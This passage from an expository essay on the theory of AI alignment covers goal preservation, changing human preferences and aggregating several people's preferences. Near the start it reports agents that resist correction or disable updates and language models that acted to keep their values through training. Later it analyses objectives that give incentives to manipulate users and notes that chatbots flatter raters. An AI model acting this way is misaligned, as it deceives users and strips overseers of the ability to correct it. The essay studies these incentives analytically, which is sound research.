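u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

The agent also correctly predicts how its modified self would act. The chess program would foresee playing badly after the change, so it would leave its utility function alone. An ignorant agent adds up utility in the same way but predicts its future actions as if it could never change. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and may do so by accident.

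Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. Goal preservation therefore depends on the agent foreseeing the effects of modifying itself and judging them by its current utility function.

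A realistic agent avoids the chess program's failure, but Everitt and colleagues note that it will resist correction if its first utility function was wrong. It will also have an incentive to stop learning if learning would change that function. Suppose the developer updates the assistant every morning to match whatever Maya then prefers. The assistant meets the strict definition every day, but today's version still plans using today's utility function. It will decline the farm invitations, and if that fails, it has a reason to disable the updates. In experiments since late 2024, some language models that expected training to change their values have acted in ways that would tend to preserve those values.

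### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument for goal-content integrity. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's goals) from ends-rationality (choosing goals for good reasons). In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button to preserve it. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall and doesn't paint. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time. They claim only that it wouldn't be instrumentally irrational for AI systems to drop their goals, not that AI systems will do so.

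In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, because when she decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall, and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one. The paper's answer is that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal, as long as it will no longer have the goal when the failure occurs.

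Whether this answer works depends partly on what rationality requires of someone who intends an end but not the necessary means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that, on the "wide-scope" view, she can meet the requirement by intending the means, dropping the end or ceasing to believe that the means are necessary. Critics object that these three responses don't seem equally rational.

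The dispute makes little difference to Maya's assistant. Its utility function ranks whole futures, and the country home scores 4 whether or not the assistant will still have that function next year. An assistant that chose the country home over the city home, which scores 9, would not be maximising expected utility. To be indifferent to losing its goal, the assistant would need a different utility function from the one it copied, one that counts a country home as a loss only while the assistant still prefers the city.

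In the same discussion, Southan says the paper's target is narrow and accepts that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons. One commenter suggests that developers will probably build systems that judge the future by their own present values, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are picked at random and finds that instrumental rationality still biases the agent towards preserving them, though a bias allows for exceptions.

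### Which preferences should count?

To let Maya change, a developer needs an objective that doesn't judge her whole future by today's preferences. People face a similar problem when they plan their own lives. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* gives the example of someone who is delighted at 20 to get a job with frequent travel, but who at 40 would strongly prefer to travel only occasionally. If she can foresee the change, advice to maximise her expected utility is incomplete, because it doesn't specify which self's utilities to use. According to the University of Bristol's page on *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks in the book whether such a person should appeal to her current, past or future values, or to "some amalgamation" of them all.

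The problem is harder for an assistant, because it can influence the person's future preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the Markov decision process to include this influence. The person has a cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world. Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which reward function scores each step.

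Three of these objectives are easy to compare in Maya's case. Suppose the assistant's third option is to oversell country life until she values a country home at 14. This option also carries a penalty of 1.

| What the assistant does | Where Maya lives | Scored by today's preferences | Scored by the preferences she ends up with | Scored by the preferences she would have had without the assistant |
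|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | Country | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Prevents the change | City | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Oversells the country | Country | 3 | 13 | 8 |

If the assistant is scored by her current preferences, it has an incentive to prevent them from changing. If it is scored by the preferences she ends up with, it has an incentive to oversell, because it can raise its score by making her easier to please. Only the scoring method in the last column gives it an incentive to leave her alone.

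The middle column also compares numbers from different utility functions, so the developer has to choose a common scale for Maya's different selves, just as they would for two different people.

Averaging her preferences over time doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant averages today's preferences with the ones she ends up with, leaving her alone scores 6.5, overselling scores 8 and preventing the change scores 9. Prevention wins because she never forms the preferences that would have counted against it. If the assistant instead averages today's preferences with the ones she would have had without its influence, leaving her alone wins with 6.5, and the other two options score 5.5 each. But this result depends on the scale, as the average of Maya's utility and her welfare did. If the developer doubles the scores from today's preferences, prevention wins again.

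### Objectives that reward influence

With only one year to score, "the preferences she has at the time" and "the preferences she has at the end" are the same. Carroll and colleagues separate them with the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at 100.

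Suppose that leaving Bob alone scores 0. If we score each moment by his preferences at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, two showings total −100 + 100 = 0 and three total 100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him. If we score every moment by his final preferences, a single showing is enough, because the converted Bob approves of it in retrospect.

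Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward when a person has two possible reward functions and the agent can switch her irreversibly from the first to the second. If the second allows a higher average reward in the long run, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch, because the gain at every step eventually outweighs any one-off loss.

Planning less far ahead removes only some of these incentives. Clickbait gets a reader's attention now but makes her trust the recommendations less later. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may not.

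Some of these objectives resemble those used to train existing systems, though Carroll and colleagues say the comparison requires simplifications. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Chatbots trained on people's judgments of finished responses come close to optimising final reward. This may help explain why some chatbots flatter their users, since a response can score well by persuading the person who rates it.

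The frozen copy corresponds to what Carroll and colleagues call initial reward. A system that optimizes it gains nothing from making a person easier to please, but can still have a reason to influence her preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system copies his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he happens to recover, it will try to convert him again.

An assistant with a frozen copy of someone's preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but doesn't pursue it. His assistant can motivate him to start. Once he is a poet he will dislike the life, which is worth −10 per step under his new preferences. An assistant with his original preferences will still get him to write poetry and keep him at it. So an assistant with a frozen copy will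 prevent a change in preferences only if the change gets in the way of what the person originally wanted, and it will cause a change if that helps achieve what they wanted.

Scoring by the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant gives the same result, because he would still have wanted to be a poet. This method worked for Maya because her own development led her to the country.

### Objectives that forbid useful change

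A developer could instead forbid influence. One of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose uses real-time reward but allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, this means the system can only do nothing. The rule also excludes changes that everyone would welcome. A therapy chatbot can't help somebody see his life differently without affecting how he evaluates things, and a tutor could hardly teach.

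Their other proposal allows a policy only if every reward function the person might come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. For every reachable θ, the policy π must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction)

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to that θ. If several policies pass, the agent picks one that no other passing policy beats for some selves without being worse for others.

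In Maya's case, preventing the change fails because the self who wants to live in the country scores it at 2, against 9 for inaction. Overselling the country fails for all her possible selves. If each self's preferences are held fixed, overselling leaves her in the same home as inaction and scores 1 lower. Finding her a cheaper mortgage would pass, because all her selves would value it.

This objective allows the assistant to change a person's preferences only if all her possible selves approve, so the more they disagree, the less the assistant may do. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy patient, Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy ways of thinking. If Charlie at that stage would rather be left alone than challenged, the chatbot is not allowed to challenge him, even if he would later be grateful.

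A developer could avoid the vetoes by treating one set of preferences as the right one, such as those the person would have with full information and no biases. Somebody would then have to decide which set that is. If it turned out to be the set that made Derek want to be a poet, the assistant would still push him into a life he disliked.

These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive best objective when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without having settled the question.

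### Can a fixed function respect change?

The only outcomes in the home example were a city home and a country home. If each outcome is a whole course of events, including how Maya's preferences developed, a fixed utility function can rank a free change of mind above a manipulated one. So the function can stay the same while the preferences it refers to change.

Suppose the assistant scores each year by Maya's preferences in that year, minus a single penalty of 20 if it changed those preferences illegitimately. Over one year, leaving her alone scores 9, preventing the change scores −11 and overselling the country scores −7, so the assistant leaves her alone. But overselling gains 5 points in every year she lives in the country and loses 1 point once. After five years the net gain is 24, which exceeds the penalty, so the assistant oversells. A larger penalty only delays this, and an infinite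 one would violate the continuity axiom. A penalty that recurred every year would prevent it if the penalty were always larger than the gain.

An assistant like this matches Maya exactly only if she feels the same way about her own future. She may instead want to protect some of her preferences from any change, even a free one. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. An assistant with an exact copy of Alice's earlier utility function would refuse. Whether a matching assistant respects a person's later changes of mind depends on whether she already wanted them respected.

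The function also needs a definition of "legitimate", which mathematics alone may not supply. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same formal example can seem sinister or benign depending on the story told about it. If the system took Bob to swimming lessons that he dreaded and came to love, the numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy theory example.

The person's own approval isn't a reliable test either. Bob would reject the conspiracy theories beforehand, but Charlie might also reject the therapy that would help him. Both might approve afterwards. In another version of Alice's story, the assistant soothes her worries about her health until she is truly content with her diet, so her approval results from the influence being judged.

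The forum post *On The Formal Definition of Alignment* looks instead at how a change comes about. It proposes that an AI should provide accurate data and valid inferences and leave the choice of values to the person. When the two discuss values, each should be about equally likely to change its mind. These conditions exclude overselling, but an assistant can also steer Maya with accurate data, by showing her nothing but reports of rural crime, all of them true. Requiring both sides to be equally persuadable is too strict in some cases, because a good teacher usually changes her pupils' minds more than they change hers. It also conflicts with an exact match, since an assistant that Maya talked into new values would no longer share her old ones.

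A more workable standard might require that Maya know the assistant is trying to influence her and why, see the main evidence on both sides, and be able to refuse or later reverse the change. Declining the farm invitations behind her back would fail this standard. Taking her to see the farm in February as well as in June would probably pass. Applying the standard still takes judgment, because somebody has to decide which evidence is important. Some changes, such as becoming a parent, are also hard to reverse even when a person chooses them freely.

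Maya's view of what is legitimate may change too. Suppose she is happy for the assistant to argue with her about politics today, but next year comes to see such arguments as manipulation. If the assistant's utility function contains today's standard, the assistant will keep arguing. If the function refers to whatever standard she holds at the time, the assistant can gain by persuading her to accept a laxer one.

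## What is there to match when an AI serves several people?

Suppose Maya and Tom share an assistant that books their holiday. Maya wants the mountains, Tom wants the beach, and both like the lake well enough.

| | Mountains | Beach | Lake | Staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

An assistant whose utility function exactly matches Maya's would book a trip to the mountains, and one whose function exactly matches Tom's would book a trip to the beach. No assistant can exactly match both, because Maya's and Tom's utility functions differ. The strict definition can apply to the pair only if they have a joint utility function.

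### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known result about joint utility functions comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that each person obeys the expected-utility axioms, that the agent obeys them too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in the group is, a condition that economists call Pareto indifference. Then the agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant:

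U_A = w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂ + … + wₙ·Uₙ + c

The holiday example shows why. Set the assistant's utility for staying at home to 0. Write w_M for a tenth of its utility for the mountains and w_T for a tenth of its utility for the beach. Now compare a coin toss between the mountains and the beach with a lottery that gives a 5/6 chance of the lake and a 1/6 chance of staying at home. Each is worth 5 to Maya and 5 to Tom, so the assistant must be indifferent as well:

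(5/6)·U_A(lake) = ½·10w_M + ½·10w_T

This gives U_A(lake) = 6w_M + 6w_T, which is Maya's 6 times her weight plus Tom's 6 times his.

The general proof that Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, sketch works in the same way. They pick out enough outcomes that any utility function over those outcomes is some weighted sum of the individual functions, plus a constant. For each outcome left over, they construct two lotteries that everyone values equally, only one of which includes it. Pareto indifference then fixes the agent's utility for that outcome. (They note that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired in several ways.)

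So far, a weight can be negative. If w_M were −1, the assistant would rather keep Maya at home than send her to the mountains, even though Tom doesn't mind either way. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) deliberately allows this, because if everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the group may have good reason to prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

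A stronger condition, strong Pareto, guarantees positive weights. It requires the agent to like one lottery at least as much as another whenever everyone does, and to strictly prefer it if at least one person also strictly prefers it. Maya prefers the mountains to staying at home and Tom is indifferent, so the assistant must prefer the mountains, which makes w_M positive.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the theorem's conclusion holds approximately for an agent that violates the Pareto condition only slightly. The agent's utility function is still close to a weighted sum.

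### Who sets the weights?

With equal weights, the assistant chooses the lake. If Tom's numbers triple, it chooses the beach.

| | Mountains | Beach | Lake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's utility plus Tom's | 10 | 10 | 12 | Lake |
| Maya's utility plus three times Tom's | 10 | 30 | 24 | Beach |

Tripling Tom's numbers changes none of his preferences, but it has the same effect as tripling his weight, and the assistant chooses the lake only if his weight is between two thirds and one and a half times Maya's. Every pair of positive weights satisfies the theorem, so the assistant could know everything about both people's preferences and still not know where to send them.

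Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal. The forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his argument that somebody who judges impartially should choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the group. She would then maximise the average of everyone's utilities, which is 5 for the mountains, 5 for the beach and 6 for the lake.

But to work out these averages, she has to compare being Maya in the mountains with being Tom on the beach. If she thinks the beach is worth 30 to Tom on Maya's scale, the averages become 5, 15 and 12. She can't tell which scale is right just from having an equal chance of being either person. The philosopher John Rawls thought she would instead make the worst-off position as good as possible, which here means choosing the lake on either scale. But this rule departs from standard decision theory.

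Peitler and Schlag propose giving everyone the same range, with 0 for a person's worst option and 1 for the best. Tripling Tom's numbers then makes no difference, and the lake wins with a total of 1.2 against 1 for each of the other trips. But the result now depends on which options are included. Suppose the travel agent adds a caving trip, which Maya values at 0 and Tom, who is terrified of caves, values at −10.

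| | Mountains | Beach | Lake | Caving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Tom, rescaled | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |

The assistant switches from the lake to the mountains because of caving, a trip that it would never book. Tom's fear of caving stretches his scale, which makes the differences between the other trips look smaller. If he lied and said that caving was no worse than the mountains, the assistant would choose the lake, which he prefers.

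In a second version of their method, Peitler and Schlag set each person's scale by all the options that could arise in that kind of situation, whether or not they are on offer. Adding the caving trip to the brochure then doesn't change anyone's scale, but somebody has to decide which trips count as possible.

They prove that no rule can satisfy strong Pareto and the expected-utility axioms, treat people alike, and ignore both what other options are available and how people feel about unavailable ones. They think it would be wrong to ignore this information anyway, and cite an example by the economist David Pearce. Under one plan, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and a cure saves the fifth. Four of the five children prefer the first plan. A planner who looks only at how the children rank these two plans can't tell how little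 the extra toy matters to each of the four, but could learn this from their preferences about dying themselves.

Money is another possible scale, but who gains more can then depend on the unit. Suppose a concert ticket is worth $3 to Maya and 50 cents to Tom, and the assistant can give Maya a ticket or Tom $2. Maya gains more in dollars, 3 to Tom's 2, but Tom gains more in tickets, because $2 is worth four tickets to him and Maya gets only one.

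The choice of scale can also change which policy comes out ahead. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a firm can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The single price is worth $18,750 more to the adults and $7,500 less to the students, so it has the higher total in dollars. On the scale from 0 to 1, the single price raises the adults from 0.25 to about 0.33 and lowers the students from 0.25 to about 0.06. If the two groups are the same size, separate prices have the higher total on this scale.

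### Is a weighted sum fair?

Suppose the lake is fully booked. With equal weights, the mountains and the beach are each worth 10 to the assistant, and so is a coin toss between them. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to this kind of indifference. The toss gives Tom a chance at the beach, which he wouldn't have if the assistant picked the mountains, and many people would call it fairer. But an agent that preferred the toss to both possible results would violate the independence axiom.

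Defenders can count fairness as part of the outcome, as they did with regret in Maya's Allais answers. "The mountains after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "the mountains because the assistant picked them". If Tom resents having had no chance, his utilities already include this. If nobody minds and the assistant still prefers the toss, it has to remember that it has already tossed the coin. Otherwise it would have a reason to toss again when the coin came up mountains, because simply picking the mountains would give Tom no chance.

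Pareto indifference itself is open to an objection from equality. The toss between the mountains and the beach is worth 5 to both Maya and Tom, and so is a toss that either gives them both a holiday worth 10 or leaves them both at home. Pareto indifference therefore requires the assistant to be indifferent between the two tosses. But the first is certain to leave one of them much happier than the other, while the second always treats them equally. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself could prefer the second, even though neither Maya nor Tom does.

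Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark questioned whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Maya's utility function records her preferences between lotteries, but her well-being might follow a different scale. For example, the lake has the highest sum of utilities, but if each person's well-being were the square of their utility, the lake would give a total well-being of 72 (36 each), while the mountains and the beach would each give 100.

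In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves replies that this objection assumes a precise measure of well-being that nobody had. Before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't determine whether Maya's 10 was more or less than twice as good as her 6. On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to use preferences between lotteries to make the idea exact, and the dispute is mostly about words. Greaves accepts a separate objection, that the theorem supports a weighted sum but not equal weights.

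Sen and Weymark's objection matters less for the strict definition, which compares only preferences, than for a developer's claim that an assistant with the joint utility function maximizes total welfare.

### When people hold different beliefs

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

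If the robot splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan, but no fixed weights would make the robot choose it. With equal weights, the robot always splits the cake, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30. If Alice's weight is more than twice Bob's, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

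In 1995 the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved that this clash is general. When people differ in both tastes and beliefs, an agent usually can't respect all their unanimous preferences and also maximise expected utility with probabilities of its own. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had proved a related result in 1979. They assumed that a group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities. They also assumed that the group adopts any probabilities on which all its members agree. Under these assumptions, a group that never chooses a plan when everyone prefers another must take all its probabilities from a single member.

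One solution is to give unanimous preferences less authority when they rest on conflicting beliefs. Alice and Bob like the bet only because they disagree about the colour, and they can't both be right about the odds. Greaves mentions an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are the final judges of their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. A robot that followed this advice would use the best probabilities it could find, keep the weights fixed and split the cake.

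Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps unanimity and gives up the fixed weights. He calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, with each judging by their own beliefs. He proves that a policy meets this standard only if the agent evaluates each person's prospects using that person's beliefs, and adjusts the weights as it learns:

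present weight = starting weight × probability the person gave to what the agent has observed

To prove this, Critch imagines that a hidden coin flip at the start decides whose view of the world is correct and whose utilities the agent should serve. The starting weights are the coin's odds. A Pareto optimal policy is then the best policy for this single problem. As evidence comes in, the agent updates the odds by Bayes' rule, so the person who predicted the evidence better gains weight.

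Suppose Maya and Tom start with equal weights. Before they choose a holiday, the assistant records the weather at home for ten days. Maya thinks each day has a 60% chance of rain, and Tom thinks 40%. Each rainy day multiplies Maya's weight relative to Tom's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each dry day divides it by 1.5. If it rains on seven of the ten days, her weight becomes 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, times his. The mountains now score about 51, the lake 36 and the beach 10, so they go to the mountains. Maya gets the holiday she wanted because she predicted the rain better, although the weather at home affects neither holiday.

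Both would agree to this policy in advance, though it looks odd. They go to the mountains if it rains on six or more days, to the beach if it rains on four or fewer, and to the lake if it rains on exactly five. Each expects about 7.5 from this, compared with 6 from booking the lake. But if the true chance of rain is 50%, each gets only about 5.2 on average, and the lake would have been better for both.

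Critch lists several gaps in this approach. An agent that ignores Tom completely is also Pareto optimal, so the starting weights still need to be justified. The principals may misreport their beliefs or utilities to gain influence. The theorem also assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. If Tom knows that Maya has seen a forecast, he should change his mind instead of betting against her. After seven days of rain, Tom also has a reason to get his own assistant.

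Weights also shift if people discount the future differently. If Maya's discount factor is 0.9 and Tom's is 0.5, rewards five steps ahead count for 0.59 in her total and 0.03 in his. A plan that gives them equal weight at the start therefore favours Maya by about 19 to 1 five steps later. If the assistant reset the weights to equal then, it would abandon its own plan. To stick to the plan, the assistant needs a reward that depends on the history as well as on the present state and action, which is what "non-Markovian" means in the title of the 2023 paper.

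### Deciding without a joint utility function

A group can also vote, but majority votes don't always produce a ranking. Suppose Maya, Tom and their friend Priya want to have dinner together.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Italian | Thai | Indian |
| Tom | Thai | Indian | Italian |
| Priya | Indian | Italian | Thai |

Two of the three prefer Italian to Thai, two prefer Thai to Indian, and two prefer Indian to Italian. Like the agency whose choices formed a cycle, an assistant that follows the majority on each pair has no utility function to match.

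The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in the early 1950s that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can always give a complete and transitive ranking, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and compare any two options using only how people rank those two. In range voting, people instead give each option a score from 0 to 1, and the option with the highest total wins. This resembles Peitler and Schlag's rescaled sum, except that each voter chooses her own scores.

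The agent could also hold a set of utility functions, like the one that represented the gaps in Maya's own preferences. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) objects that some earlier rules of this kind let the agent's set be so small that the agent could have a firm preference where everyone it serves is undecided. The paper prevents this by adding the condition that any utility function in everyone's set must also be in the agent's. Together with the usual Pareto condition, this ensures that if everyone has the same set, the agent has it too. A set can still leave a choice open, as it did with Maya's job offers. An assistant that held only Maya's function and Tom's would have no preference among the mountains, the beach and the lake.

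*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that developers shouldn't try to match a group's combined preferences. Working out what best satisfies everyone's preferences is computationally intractable, and people can gain by misreporting what they want. Developers also tend to treat people's judgments under one norm as if they were preferences about everything that matters. For example, a person may rate a reply as the more polite of two without wanting to receive it. The paper proposes that the people with a stake in an AI system negotiate standards for its role, so a travel assistant and a medical adviser might follow different rules.

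Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, also looks for principles that people can accept as fair despite their moral disagreements, rather than for the true moral theory. He doubts that developers can perfect the technical methods first and choose the values later. For example, reinforcement learning maximises a total, as utilitarianism does, and it may be hard to make such a system respect rights. With equal weights, a benefit of 0.02 to each of 1,000 people outweighs a loss of 10 to one person, but a right is supposed to protect that person however many others would gain.

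A negotiated standard can remove the need to compare people's utilities, but it can also leave everyone worse off than another option would. Suppose Maya and Tom agree to take turns choosing the holiday. They don't need to settle how much the beach means to Tom, and both can easily check that the assistant keeps to the rule. But each of them gets an average utility of 5 a year, while going to the lake every year would give each of them 6. They could add an exception for compromises that both prefer. If the assistant then never chose an option when both preferred another, even when choosing between lotteries, and also obeyed the expected-utility axioms, it would again be maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, whether or not anyone had chosen the weights.

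All of these methods require someone to decide first who belongs to the group. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* separates the companies and developers behind a system from the people it affects. In its example of predictive policing, the communities most affected by the system have the least power to correct it. A system can work almost perfectly and openly for one group at another's expense, so the paper treats alignment as a matter for institutions that let the people affected challenge the objectives. A weighted sum also gives people a motive to change who is in the group. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to an AI that serves everyone, raises the possibility that people would destroy or modify others to tilt the sum in their own favour.
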